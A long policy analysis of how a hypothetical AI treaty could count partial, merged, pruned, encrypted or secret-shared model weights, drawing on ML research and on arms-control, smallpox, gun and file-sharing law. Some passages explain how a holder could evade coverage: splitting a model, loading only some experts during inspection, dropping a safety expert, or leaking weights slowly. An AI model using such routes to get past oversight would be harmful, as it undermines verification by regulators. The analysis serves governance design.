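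How models are combined matters as much as the share. In a smaller experiment with four datasets, Shi and colleagues compared FlexOlmo with a plain average of models trained on the same data. The averaged model scored 17.5 on mathematics, and FlexOlmo scored 50.7.

Even the share can change without much effect on what the model can do. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) compressed six of the FlexOlmo experts into adapters for the public model. This cut the whole model from 33.27 billion parameters to 10.75 billion, and its average test score rose slightly, from 45.46 to 47.18. They chose the adapters' sizes partly by scores on the same tests, which may explain the gain, but the compression did little damage.

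If the public model has 7 billion parameters, the six private experts made up about 79 percent of the weights before compression and 35 percent after. A treaty with a 50 percent rule would have treated the two versions differently, although the second came from the first and did the same work. Pirchert and colleagues also found that adapters had to be larger for reasoning tests than for knowledge tests. A size limit would therefore tend to miss added knowledge, which may be the dangerous part in some fields.

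The table applies the rules to five merged models. The share is each covered parent's proportion in the blend.

| Merged model | Any covered parent, or compute of the largest parent | Covered parent supplies over 25% | Compute added, each run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separately trained models of 6×10^25, stacked | Not covered | Not covered | Covered (1.2×10^26) |
| Two fine-tuned versions of one 9×10^25 base | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered (9.4×10^25) |
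| Six such versions | Not covered | Not covered | Covered (1.02×10^26) |
| 90% public checkpoint, 10% Corvus | Covered | Not covered | Covered (3×10^26) |
| Corvus averaged with a fine-tuned version of itself | Covered | Covered | Covered (just over 3×10^26) |

Adding up distinct training runs covers everything the any-parent rule does, because a merged model's total is never less than its largest parent's. The any-parent rule is still useful where records are poor, because if an inspector can establish that Corvus is one of the parents, the others don't affect the result.

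### One encoder in two models

Shared components are difficult to count because one file can be part of several models. Corvus and a program that sorts holiday photographs, for example, use the same image encoder. If another company trained the encoder and both developers adopted it, neither model is a parent of the other, and the photograph sorter inherits nothing from Corvus. But if the encoder learned its weights during Corvus's training and Corvus's developer released it later, the sorter contains part of a covered model. The any-parent rule would then cover the sorter, even if this encoder were no more capable than the one trained by the other company.

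Adding compute requires deciding how much of Corvus's training compute to count for the encoder. If the encoder has 400 million parameters, it is 1/2,500 of Corvus, and its proportional share would be 1.2×10^23 operations, which keeps the sorter far below the threshold. Someone could object that all parts of a model adjust to one another during training, so all 3×10^26 operations helped to shape the encoder. The Commission's rule on merged weights does not address this.

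Proportional counting gives the sensible answer for the photograph sorter, but it would be a poor general rule. A third of Corvus would count as only 10^26 operations, which does not exceed the threshold, so a sender could divide Corvus into three parts that the treaty would not cover. A treaty that used proportional counting for shared components would have to restrict it to parts with a limited function of their own, such as encoders.

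### One base with a thousand adapters

Suppose a company keeps one copy of Corvus on a server with 1,000 adapters for different customers. A treaty could count the base model once, which gives one covered model, or count it again for each adapter, which gives 1,000. If the treaty allowed each country 20 models, the second method would put this one server at 50 times the limit.

The company could also add each adapter to a separate copy of Corvus and save 1,000 complete models, about 1,000 TB in all. Together, these models would do exactly what the server did before. For a ceiling on the number of different models, it makes sense for a treaty to count the base once in both cases and list the adapters beneath it. For security, its rules on storage and transfer would need to count copies, because a thief needs only one of the 1,000 complete files.

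### Experts that users can add and remove

The parts of a FlexOlmo model can exist separately for years. A user adds an expert by including its weights in the model and adding one row of numbers to the router, and removes it by taking both out. Neither step requires further training. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

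Danish researchers, including some of those behind FlexMoRE, want to build on this. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes their aim as letting users download only the languages and subjects they need and run the combined model on their own hardware. The model to be assessed under a treaty might then exist only on a user's computer.

This design helps with counting because each expert is a separate file with its own training data and an identifiable owner. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model tend to specialise in things like punctuation and prepositions, so declaring a single expert would not be meaningful.

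Counting every possible model would be impractical. A public base with seven optional experts can form 128 different combinations, and each would need its own entry.

The test results fit much better with counting an expert only when someone combines it with others. The public model averaged 42.4 over 31 tests. Each of the seven private experts scored lower by itself, but the combined model averaged 52.4. An inspector who tested the experts one at a time would conclude that all seven were worse than a model anyone can download.

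It is hard to decide when a model has been assembled. A much larger version of FlexOlmo might have a public base that took 9×10^25 operations to train and seven experts that each took 4.5×10^24. The base and two experts would total 9.9×10^25. Adding a third expert would raise the total to 1.035×10^26, and the treaty would then cover the model. If only the running components counted, an owner could keep all seven experts on one disk, load two of them during an inspection and load the rest afterwards.

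A safer rule would count each expert once and add up everything that one party holds for the same base, whether or not the party has assembled it. Scher and colleagues' rule for chip clusters works similarly. Three companies in different states could then each hold the base and one expert without having a covered model, but a company that collected all three experts would have one. The treaty would regulate the transfer of the third expert, even though that file took less than a twentieth of the threshold to train.

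Counting by expert also makes upgrades easier to record. Morrison and colleagues replaced an older code expert with a better one without retraining the rest. A state that had declared the experts separately would need to change only one entry after such an upgrade.

But some experts make a model safer, and they are as easy to leave out as the others. In the same experiments, a version with experts for mathematics, code and tool use scored 74.9 on safety tests, which include refusing harmful requests. Adding the safety expert raised the score to 94.0. The maths and tool-use scores barely moved, and the code score rose by less than two points. Someone who left out the safety expert would get a less safe model with nearly the same abilities. Treaty tests run only on the version with every expert installed would understate what the holder could do with the parts.

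## What can someone do with only part of the weights?

FlexOlmo's developers trained its experts so that users could add and remove them. But most partial models exist because someone divided the weights for a practical reason or deleted some to save memory. The result may be useless or nearly as good as the whole model, depending on which weights remain.

### Why people split weights

Corvus comes in a hundred files so that if a download fails, the user only has to fetch one 10 GB file again. Storage systems also divide files so that the data survives a broken disk. A system might keep block A on one disk, block B on another and their sum, A + B, on a third. It could then recalculate any one from the other two.

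Running a large model requires a further split. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so Corvus's weights alone would fill 13 chips. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the usual ways of dividing a model among chips. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of layers, and each chip passes its results to the next. Tensor parallelism cuts every matrix into slices, so that each chip does part of every multiplication. Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over many chips. Developers combine these methods to suit their hardware. Meta used pipeline and tensor parallelism to train its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, while DeepSeek used pipeline and expert parallelism for V3, but not tensor parallelism.

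Suppose Corvus has 100 layers and each storage file holds about one of them. One file alone produces nothing useful, because a layer can only transform the previous layer's output. The other 99 files may be close to a working model. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing some layers made almost no difference, but removing others made the models much worse at maths and coding, though they could usually still summarise text.

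By contrast, someone with one eighth of every matrix has 125 GB of Corvus, more than twelve times the size of one storage file, but no complete layer.

### Half of the layers

Deleting layers can work because each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

x_next = x + f(x)

If a block of layers changes its input only slightly, someone can remove the block and join the layers on either side.

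In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) ran sample text through a model and measured how much each block of layers changed it. They removed the block that changed it least, which was usually deep in the model, and repaired the join by training an adapter on 164 or 328 million tokens. Each experiment fitted on one chip. The Llama 2 models kept most of their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, until 45 to 55 percent of their layers were removed, when accuracy dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came at about 35 percent for Mistral 7B and 20 percent for the Qwen models.

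Half a model is less useful than these results suggest, because the same study found that scores on grade-school maths fell as soon as any layers were missing. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) later found worse damage to long reasoning in tests of Qwen3-8B on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. The model's AIME score was close to zero once a tenth of the layers were gone, although its MMLU score declined only gradually. Pruned models often got stuck in loops, checking the same case repeatedly. Retraining on 10,000 worked solutions helped but did not restore the original performance.

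Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and retrained it on answers the intact model had written. The pruned model kept nearly 90 percent of its accuracy on multiple-choice tests but only 63 percent on tasks that required a written answer. Even when they retrained pruned models specifically for GSM8K, a grade-school maths test, Llama scored 51.5 percent, down from 79.3 for the intact model, and Mistral scored 11.3, down from 46.1.

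Models with certain layers missing lost some of their ability to do basic arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues gave them sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer, and the models still got many wrong. The failures therefore didn't come only from failing to stay coherent over a long answer.

More retraining may not be enough either. The same researchers tested Minitron, a public model made by removing half of the layers from a Llama model and retraining the rest on about 94 billion tokens. Minitron scored only about half as high as the original on GSM8K. They treat this result as only suggestive, because Minitron's developers used different data and methods. Retraining half of a dense Corvus on 94 billion tokens would take about 2.8×10^23 operations, roughly a thousandth of what training the full model took. Wang and colleagues leave open whether retraining on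 a much larger scale would work.

These experimenters all started with the complete model. They used it to choose which layers to delete, and some also used it to write the retraining data. Someone who has only half of Corvus can do neither. If that half consisted of every second layer, it would probably perform worse than the models in these experiments, because it would lack many of the early layers that all the later ones depend on.

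### Half of the experts

Removing experts can do much less damage, since a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of them for each token anyway. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, tested this on models of up to a trillion parameters, with no retraining afterwards. Their method runs sample text through the model and gives each expert j a score:

S_j = the average of g_j(x) × ‖f_j(x)‖ over the tokens x that the router sends to expert j

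Here g_j(x) is the weight that the router gives the expert for that token, and ‖f_j(x)‖ is the size of the expert's output. A rarely used expert can still score highly if it has a large effect when it is used. The method deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) explains that the router then picks the same number of experts per token as before, from those that remain.

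The largest model tested was Kimi K2, which has 384 experts in each layer that uses them. The table gives its scores in percent. "Bug fixing" is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

| Version of Kimi K2 | Coding | Bug fixing | Tool use over several turns | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experts | 63.1 | 55.4 | 35.5 | 78.0 |
| Half, chosen by the score above | 62.4 | 57.6 | 16.4 | 64.3 |
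| Half, chosen by how often the router uses them | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 43.9 |

The two halves contain the same number of weights from the same model, but one writes code almost as well as the original and the other can hardly write code.

The losses are also nearly the reverse of those from missing layers. Models with missing layers could still answer multiple-choice questions but could not reason well, whereas the better half of Kimi K2 kept its coding ability but did worse on multiple choice. This is probably largely because Lasby and colleagues chose the experts using sample text that included a lot of code. When they used general web text on other models, coding scores collapsed, in some cases to zero.

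Whoever chooses the sample text largely determines which abilities survive. Lasby and colleagues did not test dangerous abilities, but nothing in their method is specific to code. A treaty therefore can't assume that half of a mixture-of-experts model lacks the dangerous abilities of the whole.

### Nested models and lower precision

Developers can also train a model so that it contains a smaller working model. The feed-forward part of each layer consists of many units called neurons. Keeping only the first half of them in every layer would seriously damage an ordinary model, because ordinary training doesn't order them by importance. *MatFormer* (2023) describes a way to train several sizes together. The smallest uses the first few neurons of each layer, the next uses those and some more, and so on up to the full model. Anyone with the full weights can then extract a smaller model that works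 without retraining.

Google used this design for Gemma 3n, which it released in 2025 for phones and laptops. The larger version has about 8 billion parameters and contains the smaller one, which has about 5 billion. The smaller model is generally weaker, but it is a finished product.

Feed-forward layers make up around 60 percent of a typical language model. A nested version of Corvus with half of the feed-forward neurons would therefore keep about 70 percent of the weights, or 700 GB. A rule that covered any set of files with more than half of Corvus's weights would treat this version as Corvus, though its abilities might be closer to those of a smaller model below the threshold.

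Lowering the precision of the weights makes the file smaller without removing any weights. Each weight can take one of 256 values at 8 bits and one of 16 at 4 bits, so software rounds it to the nearest available value and stores a scaling factor for each group of weights. With steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4. A 4-bit copy of Corvus would be a little over 500 GB and still contain every layer and every expert.

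The Kimi K2 in the table was already a 4-bit copy. After half of its experts were removed, it took up roughly 260 GB, about a quarter of the size of a complete 8-bit copy, and still wrote code nearly as well as before. 500 GB of Corvus could be fifty of its storage files, half of its layers, half of its experts or a complete copy at lower precision.

### Can someone rebuild the missing part?

There has been little research on this, and none of the studies below restores a large model from half of its weights. The closest is *All is Not Lost* (2025), which deals with losing a block of layers when a machine fails during training. The method replaces the lost block with a weighted average of the neighbouring blocks, then continues training. In an early test on a model with 500 million parameters, the researchers compared this with other ways of filling the gap. The average gives training a better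 starting point than random numbers, but doesn't recover the lost weights. An earlier study, *Agent Embeddings* (2018), filled in missing weights in tiny networks that balance a pole, and many of the repaired networks were still noticeably worse than the originals.

Other work starts with all the weights present. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters repaired a damaged copy of itself by changing 158,399 weights, or 0.013 percent of those in the matrices it worked on. Of the four model sizes tested, only this one succeeded. Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, solved a puzzle by recovering the exact order of a network's 96 shuffled, unlabelled layers from about 10^122 possible arrangements. Park used the training data and relied on recognisable patterns in layers that had trained together. The contents of a missing part are much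 harder to recover than the order of the layers was in that network, since the remaining weights may contain little information about them.

### Shares that reveal nothing

The examples so far involve parts that contain real weights. With secret sharing, a technique from cryptography, someone can hold files larger than the whole model and still know nothing about it. The simplest case is the earlier example of splitting weights into two lists, both of which are needed to recover them. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) shows how to make any number of shares and choose how many are needed to recover the data.

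Suppose the secret is a single weight, 5, and the owner wants five shares of which any three are enough. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 13. The owner picks two random numbers, here 4 and 2, and writes

q(x) = 5 + 4x + 2x²

The shares are the values of q at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 11, 8, 9, 1 and 10. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can find it and read off its value at zero, which is the secret. For the first three holders, the calculation is

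3×11 − 3×8 + 9 = 18

and 18 leaves a remainder of 5.

The first two holders can work out only that the secret is 9 plus the third share. The third share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 12, so the secret is too. More computing power wouldn't help them, because their two shares contain no information about the secret.

To share all of Corvus, the owner would repeat this for every weight with fresh random numbers. Each share would be about as large as Corvus, so the five together would take up 5 TB. Someone with two shares would have 2 TB of data, twice the size of the model, but could learn nothing about the weights from it. With a third share, they could recover the whole model. If the owner had simply cut Corvus into five parts of 200 GB, someone with two parts would have 400 GB of real weights, perhaps dozens of intact layers, but even someone with four parts would be missing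 a fifth of the model.

Encryption has a similar effect with much less storage. An encrypted copy of Corvus takes up 1 TB, and a typical key takes up 32 bytes. Without the key, the copy is useless unless someone breaks the cipher, whereas the security of two of Shamir's shares doesn't depend on a cipher. Shamir pointed out that encrypting data still leaves a key to protect, and proposed splitting the key into shares.

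Both methods also differ from ordinary cuts in that the model becomes usable all at once. Someone who collects more and more of Corvus's layers gets a gradually better model, while someone with an encrypted copy can't use any of it until they get the 32-byte key, and then they have the complete model.

### Models that no participant holds whole

Normally, someone has all the weights before they are split. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) proposed "Protocol Models", which many people would train together while each held only a part. Extracting a usable copy would take at least as much computing power as training the model again. The aim was commercial, since contributors could charge for access only if nobody could take the full weights for themselves.

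The company Pluralis Research has since built much of this. One obstacle was the amount of data that passes between stages, the groups of layers that different participants hold. In *Subspace Networks* (2025), Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues compressed that traffic by up to 99 percent, enough to train a model over home internet connections. Avraham and colleagues then trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters split into seven stages. Over 40 days in 2026, outside contributors supplied 330 machines, most with consumer graphics chips, and each machine held one stage. The programs that passed data between stages held no weights.

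No single volunteer ever had the full weights, but Pluralis could have put the whole model together. The company had its own machines in every stage, ran the first and last stages alone and saved regular checkpoints. Avraham and colleagues nevertheless write that no single party ever had the full weights.

The run took 3.08×10^22 operations, about 1/3,200 of the imagined treaty's threshold. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a later 13-billion-parameter run, but that run was a systems test with far fewer tokens. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, the largest models trained this way have used about 1,000 times less compute than centralized ones. Avraham and colleagues expect the communication problem to ease as models grow, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation within each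 stage.

A volunteer might still collect every stage over time by leaving and rejoining under new names. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence in which neighbouring stages keep changing their weights in ways that cancel out. For example, one stage might multiply by 6 and the next by 10, then later by 12 and 5, and later still by 60 and 1. The total is 60 each time, but a volunteer who combined the first version of one stage with the last version of the next would multiply by 6 and 1 and get 6. The real method uses random matrices instead of single numbers.

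Long and colleagues tested the defence by cutting a Llama model with about a billion parameters at every layer and joining layers from different times. The result predicted text about as badly as an untrained model. Retraining it to a set level of performance took at least 60 percent of the compute needed to reach that level from scratch. The test ran on a single machine, and the defence assumes that most participants are honest. They also acknowledge that nobody could inspect or disable the weights of such a model, which would be a serious problem for a treaty.

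### Why size and percentage are poor measures

The table applies these findings to Corvus. Most of the evidence comes from much smaller models, so the last column is a rough expectation.

| What someone holds | Size | What it can probably do |
|---|---|---|
| One of 100 storage files | 10 GB | Nothing alone |
| Half of the layers, chosen with the complete model | 500 GB | After light retraining, answer some factual questions but reason badly |
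| Half of the experts, chosen for one subject | About 500 GB | Nearly match Corvus in that subject and do worse in others, with no retraining |
| A nested smaller model, if Corvus had one | 700 GB | Work as a weaker general model |
| A complete 4-bit copy | Just over 500 GB | Nearly everything Corvus can do |
| An encrypted copy without its key | 1 TB | Nothing |
| Every stage, but from different times | 1 TB | Nothing without very extensive retraining |
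| Two shares out of five, where three are enough | 2 TB | Nothing |

Neither the size of a part nor its percentage of the weights predicts what someone can do with it. The three largest holdings in the table are useless as they stand, and the most useful one is about half the size of Corvus.

Long and colleagues come closer by dividing the compute someone would need to produce an equally good model from what they hold by the compute it took to train the original. The ratio is close to 0 for a good 4-bit copy and 1 for two of Shamir's shares, which save no compute. For stages from different times, it was at least 0.6. If that held for Corvus, the repair would take at least 1.8×10^26 operations, enough to exceed the treaty's threshold for a training run.

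The ratio has a weakness as a legal test because it is based on restoring a model to the original's quality in every respect. Someone who wanted only one ability might need no further training, as was the case for coding with the better half of Kimi K2. The ratio is unknown for half of a large model's layers. The Minitron result suggests only that 94 billion tokens were too few to restore a much smaller model's reasoning.

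## How have treaties and courts treated fragments of a controlled thing?

A treaty therefore needs a test other than size for deciding when a fragment counts. Treaty drafters, health officials and judges have faced the same problem with missiles, chemical weapons, viruses, guns and films. Their rules differ in large part according to who has the missing pieces and how hard those pieces are to get.

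### One part stands for the whole

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START I, limited long-range missiles. Some of these are transported in stages, the rocket sections that burn one after another. Without a rule, a three-stage missile in three crates could count as three missiles, one or none. Under the text in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START 1 treaty*, if a party keeps its missiles in stages, the first stage "shall be considered to be an ICBM or SLBM of that type" (missiles launched from land and from submarines). The text of New START, the 2010 successor treaty, in Atomwaffen A-Z's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* repeats this rule alongside one for missiles stored whole.

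The rule suits missiles because each has exactly one first stage and cannot fly without it. The first stage is also bulky, so inspectors can count first stages and ignore the other parts.

No ordinary weight file works like a first stage. If a treaty designated the file with Corvus's first layer, the owner could split the weights differently so that every file held a slice of that layer. A sender could also hand over the other 99 files, leaving the recipient to replace only a hundredth of the model. Half of Corvus would count as a whole model or as nothing, depending on whether it included the designated layer.

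A decryption key is a closer equivalent to a missile's first stage. If a party kept every copy of Corvus encrypted, a treaty could count keys. But a first stage usually weighs tens of tonnes, while a 32-byte key fits on a slip of paper, and the original stays in place when someone copies it.

Another START I rule applies better to model weights. When a crew removes a deployed missile from its launcher without replacing it, the missile still counts as being inside. A similar rule would stop a state from lowering its count by moving a model from running machines into storage.

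### Every part counts

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers the parts of a chemical weapon as well as the whole. Article II defines chemical weapons as the following, "together or separately": toxic chemicals and their precursors, the munitions that would release them, and equipment specifically designed for using those munitions. An empty shell built to spread nerve gas is therefore a chemical weapon.

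The drafters had good reason to include precursors. A binary weapon keeps two less dangerous chemicals apart until someone fires it, when they mix and form the poison. If only the finished poison counted as a chemical weapon, a state could stockpile binary shells and truthfully deny having chemical weapons. The Convention singles out the "key component", the precursor that does most to determine the final product's toxicity and reacts rapidly with the others.

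Applied to Corvus, the phrase "together or separately" would cover each of the hundred files, wherever it was, and either half of the model, so a sender could not avoid coverage by choosing a different way to split the model.

Industry uses many of the same chemicals, so a ban could cover too much. The Convention deals with this by exempting chemicals intended for permitted purposes, such as farming or medicine, if the types and quantities fit those purposes. For example, a factory that holds a plausible amount of a precursor for making pesticide does not have a chemical weapon.

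This exemption would work well for the image encoder that Corvus shares with a photograph sorter, because the sorter needs one encoder and no more. It would work less well for half of Corvus. Quantity is useful evidence with chemicals because a pesticide maker rarely needs a hundred tonnes of something that only a weapons programme uses in bulk. With weights, one copy is enough for any purpose, so quantity is weak evidence of the holder's intentions. An AI treaty with the same structure would have to rely on the type of part and on a reason for having it that doesn't involve running Corvus.

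### A fifth of the smallpox virus

The World Health Organization (WHO) has used a fixed fraction of the genome to limit fragments of the variola virus, which causes smallpox. After the eradication of smallpox, governments reduced the known stocks of the virus to two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Other scientists still wanted pieces of its DNA for work on tests, drugs and vaccines. A WHO committee therefore recommended in 1994 that no other laboratory hold cloned pieces amounting to more than 20 percent of the genome "at any one time", according to the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999).

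The fraction is only one part of a longer set of rules, which WHO's *The Independent Advisory Group on Public Health Implications of Synthetic Biology Technology* (2015) reprints in the version of May 2008:

- A laboratory may not pass the DNA to anyone else without WHO's authorisation, and must report each year on what it has.
- Laboratories may freely exchange fragments of up to 500 base pairs (the units of DNA) as standards for diagnostic kits, if these add up to no more than 20 percent.
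- Making a longer piece requires WHO's approval, and nobody may try to make the full genome.
- Nobody may insert the DNA into related poxviruses, or handle certain of those viruses in the rooms where they study it.

The genome has about 186,000 base pairs, so the limit is about 37,000, or 74 of the freely exchangeable fragments. For Corvus, 20 percent would be 200 GB, or twenty of its hundred files.

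WHO's scientific advisers explained that the rules were meant to prevent anyone from reconstructing the virus, partly by keeping each laboratory's share far below a complete genome. This supports a low limit but doesn't explain why it should be 20 percent rather than 10 or 30. The ban on related viruses in the same room addresses another step in reconstruction. Poxvirus DNA is not infectious alone and needs a living cell infected with a helper virus, so the ban keeps the fragments away from viruses that could make the DNA infectious.

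WHO makes an exception for DNA microarrays, which are test plates with many short pieces of DNA fixed to them. Laboratories need no permission for a microarray that covers the entire genome, as long as each piece is shorter than 80 base pairs and chemically bound to the plate. Presumably WHO allowed this because no one could easily join thousands of such pieces into a virus. A treaty could likewise let inspectors keep small, scattered samples of Corvus's weights for comparison, even if over the years the samples came from every layer.

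A percentage limit on weights would have to count weights, not bytes, because a complete 4-bit copy of Corvus takes up only half as many bytes as the original. Limiting what a recipient holds "at any one time" would also work poorly for files. A laboratory that destroys its first fifth of the genome before receiving the next no longer has the first, but someone who deletes twenty files may have another copy. A treaty would therefore do better to add up everything a recipient has ever received.

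The larger weakness is that a limit on pieces works only while the rest is hard to get. By 2015 scientists had published about 50 variola genomes, and companies sold made-to-order DNA. WHO's advisers concluded that a skilled technician, or an undergraduate used to working with viruses, could recreate variola in as little as three months, and that destroying the two official stocks would no longer be irrevocable. The review *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory* reports that researchers later recreated horsepox, a related virus, from chemically synthesized fragments, but that nobody has done so with variola. Similarly, a 20 percent limit would become pointless if Corvus's weights leaked onto the internet.

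It is unclear how far governments have put the limit into law. The 2015 advisory group thought it unlikely that any member state had done so. According to *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), many countries follow the policy and some have legislated stricter limits on fragments, but most biologists have never heard of WHO's guidelines.

WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2016) records that its research committee revised the rules in 2016 and urged states to adopt them as national law. Scientists must now ask permission to express even one variola gene, that is, to make a cell produce what the gene encodes. This control depends on a fragment's function, regardless of its length. The 20 percent limit was still in place in 2018. The committee still oversees the distribution of variola DNA, and in 2024 governments agreed to keep the virus stocks, with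 another review due by 2029 (WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*).

### Eighty-five percent of the same virus

American criminal law uses a much higher percentage for the same virus. A 2004 statute makes unauthorised possession of variola punishable by 25 years to life in prison. It defines variola as a virus that can cause human smallpox, or any derivative of variola major, the more deadly form, that contains "more than 85 percent of the gene sequence" of variola major or variola minor. This percentage helps to define the finished virus, whereas WHO's limits the building materials that a laboratory may have.

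The percentage caused trouble because harmless relatives of variola closely resemble it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of the Definition of "Variola Virus"* (2008) considered whether the law might cover vaccinia, the virus used to make smallpox vaccine, which could exceed the 85 percent threshold by one method of comparison. The department concluded that the law did not, because it read "derivative" to mean something people make from variola or its components. That reading excludes natural relatives, however similar their genes are. A federal advisory board had wanted Congress to repeal the law because scientists could not meaningfully define a dangerous virus by similarity alone.

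Weights would cause the same trouble, because two companies that lightly fine-tune one public base could end up with nearly identical numbers even though one model is harmless and the other helps to make weapons. A treaty that relied on percentage similarity would also need a word like "derivative", and then evidence of where the weights came from. The statute's alternative test, whether the virus can cause smallpox, does not depend on a percentage. A comparable test for half of Corvus would be whether it can still do what made Corvus dangerous.

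### A set of parts under one person's control

The US Internal Revenue Code's definition of a machinegun covers some conversion parts on their own. It also covers any combination of parts from which a machinegun can be assembled, if the parts are "in the possession or under the control of a person". This applies even if the person has not assembled anything and keeps the parts in different places, such as a home and a rented garage.

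This clause works well for the hundred files when they have one owner. A company that spread Corvus over data centres in three countries and could retrieve every file would control a complete set. The clause would not cover half of Corvus unless the holder could make a working model from that half.

*Bondi v. VanDerStok*, which the US Supreme Court decided by seven votes to two in March 2025, adds a test of how much effort it takes to complete the thing. The Gun Control Act covers a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire, and a 2022 federal regulation applied this to kits for building guns at home. The Court rejected a challenge to the regulation as a whole. Its main example was a kit with all the parts of a pistol, which someone new to the product had made into a working gun in 21 minutes with common tools. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion left open the possibility that other kits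 might be too incomplete, or take too much work to finish, to count as weapons.

Under a similar test, the hundred files together are plainly a model, because one command loads them. A well-chosen half of Corvus's experts might need no work, while half of its layers might reason badly even after a lot of retraining. The test rightly treats these two halves differently, whereas a percentage threshold would not.

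A test based on how much work it would take to complete a fragment leaves uncertainty about what is covered. Gun owners can count the minutes and tools needed, but courts still disagree about how much work is too much. For weights, the equivalent measure is the compute and skill needed to complete the model. Methods and chips keep improving, so a fragment that was useless when a state declared it might become easy to repair a few years later.

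### Pieces of a film that nobody can play

File-sharing cases come closest to the hundred files, since the controlled thing is a digital file and the defendants had only pieces of it. BitTorrent software cuts a film into small pieces. A user's computer fetches these from many other users in no particular order, and offers each piece to others as soon as it arrives. The users exchanging one film at one time are called a swarm. Someone who leaves the swarm early may have uploaded a few pieces that no video player can open.

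Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed this in its "Konferenz der Tiere" judgment of 6 December 2017, named after an animated film. It held that users of a file-sharing network are jointly liable for copyright infringement, as marken.legal's *Filesharing case law in the course of time* reports. That summary calls them accomplices, while the headline in the law journal GRUR-Prax (2018) uses the stronger German term *Mittäter*, or joint perpetrators. Under German law, people who knowingly carry out a plan together are each responsible for the whole of it, so a lookout can be guilty of robbery without touching the money. The court therefore didn't need to find that any one user had supplied a playable film, because the users had knowingly supplied it together.

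The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021 without relying on joint guilt. Mircom, a film rights holder, wanted the Belgian internet provider Telenet to identify the customers behind several thousand internet addresses. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the court ruled that uploading pieces of a protected file makes the work available to the public, even if the pieces are unusable in themselves. The operative text, in SCL's *CJEU rules on interpretation of Copyright Directive, IP Enforcement Directive*, is slightly more qualified, describing pieces that become usable only "as from a certain download rate".

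The judges reasoned that any user can easily rebuild the film from the pieces on other users' computers, so each uploader helps make the whole film available to everyone (Wiggin's *Court of Justice of European Union rules on copyright infringement*). The Court therefore set no minimum number of pieces, according to a passage quoted in TorrentFreak's *EU Court*. It did require knowledge. A user is responsible after actively choosing the software and being "duly informed of its characteristics" (Wolters Kluwer's *CJEU in C-597/19 Mircom*).

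In both cases, taking part in the exchange was enough, even without possessing the whole. By that reasoning, three people who each offered a third of Corvus to anyone who asked would each be supplying Corvus. So would someone who offered a single file, if the other 99 were also on offer. A company that stored an unlabelled file for a customer without knowing what it was would probably not be responsible.

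These rulings depend on a swarm that jointly supplies all the pieces, so they would not cover half of Corvus if nobody could get the other half. They also concern offering files to others, and a state that keeps thirty files without sharing any has done nothing comparable to an upload.

Enforcement depended on seeing who took part. Mircom had records of users' internet addresses, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-597/19 M.I.C.M* (2021) allows rights holders to collect these systematically under certain conditions. The addresses were visible because BitTorrent users connect openly to strangers. Governments that sent weight files over a private line would not expose their addresses in this way.

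### Slow leaks and encrypted copies

A sender can also divide a model over time. The security conditions in the American AI Diffusion Rule required closer control of any interface through which someone could extract a model's weights within six months. The test was how much could be extracted in that time, however small each message.

For Corvus, the limit works out at 1 TB in about 15.8 million seconds, or 63 kilobytes per second. A slow home internet connection is faster than that, and ordinary text output can also exceed it. A model serving a thousand users at once, each receiving 50 tokens per second at about four bytes per token, sends out 200 kilobytes per second. A busy service would therefore need the closer control even if it sent only answers.

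A limit based on the whole model gives little protection to its parts. At 63 kilobytes per second, one of the hundred files could be transferred out in under two days, and a 4 GB adapter in less than 18 hours. Ten interfaces, each just below the limit, could together release all of Corvus in 18 days if the limit applied to each one separately. A treaty that used such a limit would need to count the total flow across all of a holder's interfaces and all transfers to the same recipient.

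The Bureau of Industry and Security applied some of the Diffusion Rule's security guidelines to the weights themselves. Companies based in favoured countries could keep controlled weights in many other places without a licence only if the building met three of the guidelines. These conditions applied even if the building's operator had no special status with the US government.

American export law is less strict about encrypted files. Under section 734.18 of the export regulations, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if it is protected by strong end-to-end encryption and no third party has the means to decrypt it. The owner also must not deliberately store it in Russia or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Under this rule, a company could apparently keep all of Corvus on a server in Brazil without exporting it.

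Under the next section of the regulations, 734.19, handing over a key or password requires the same permission as handing over the technology, if the sender knows that doing so will release the technology. A 32-byte key therefore has the same legal status as the terabyte of data it unlocks, much as an activation token has the same status as the locked network switch it enables.

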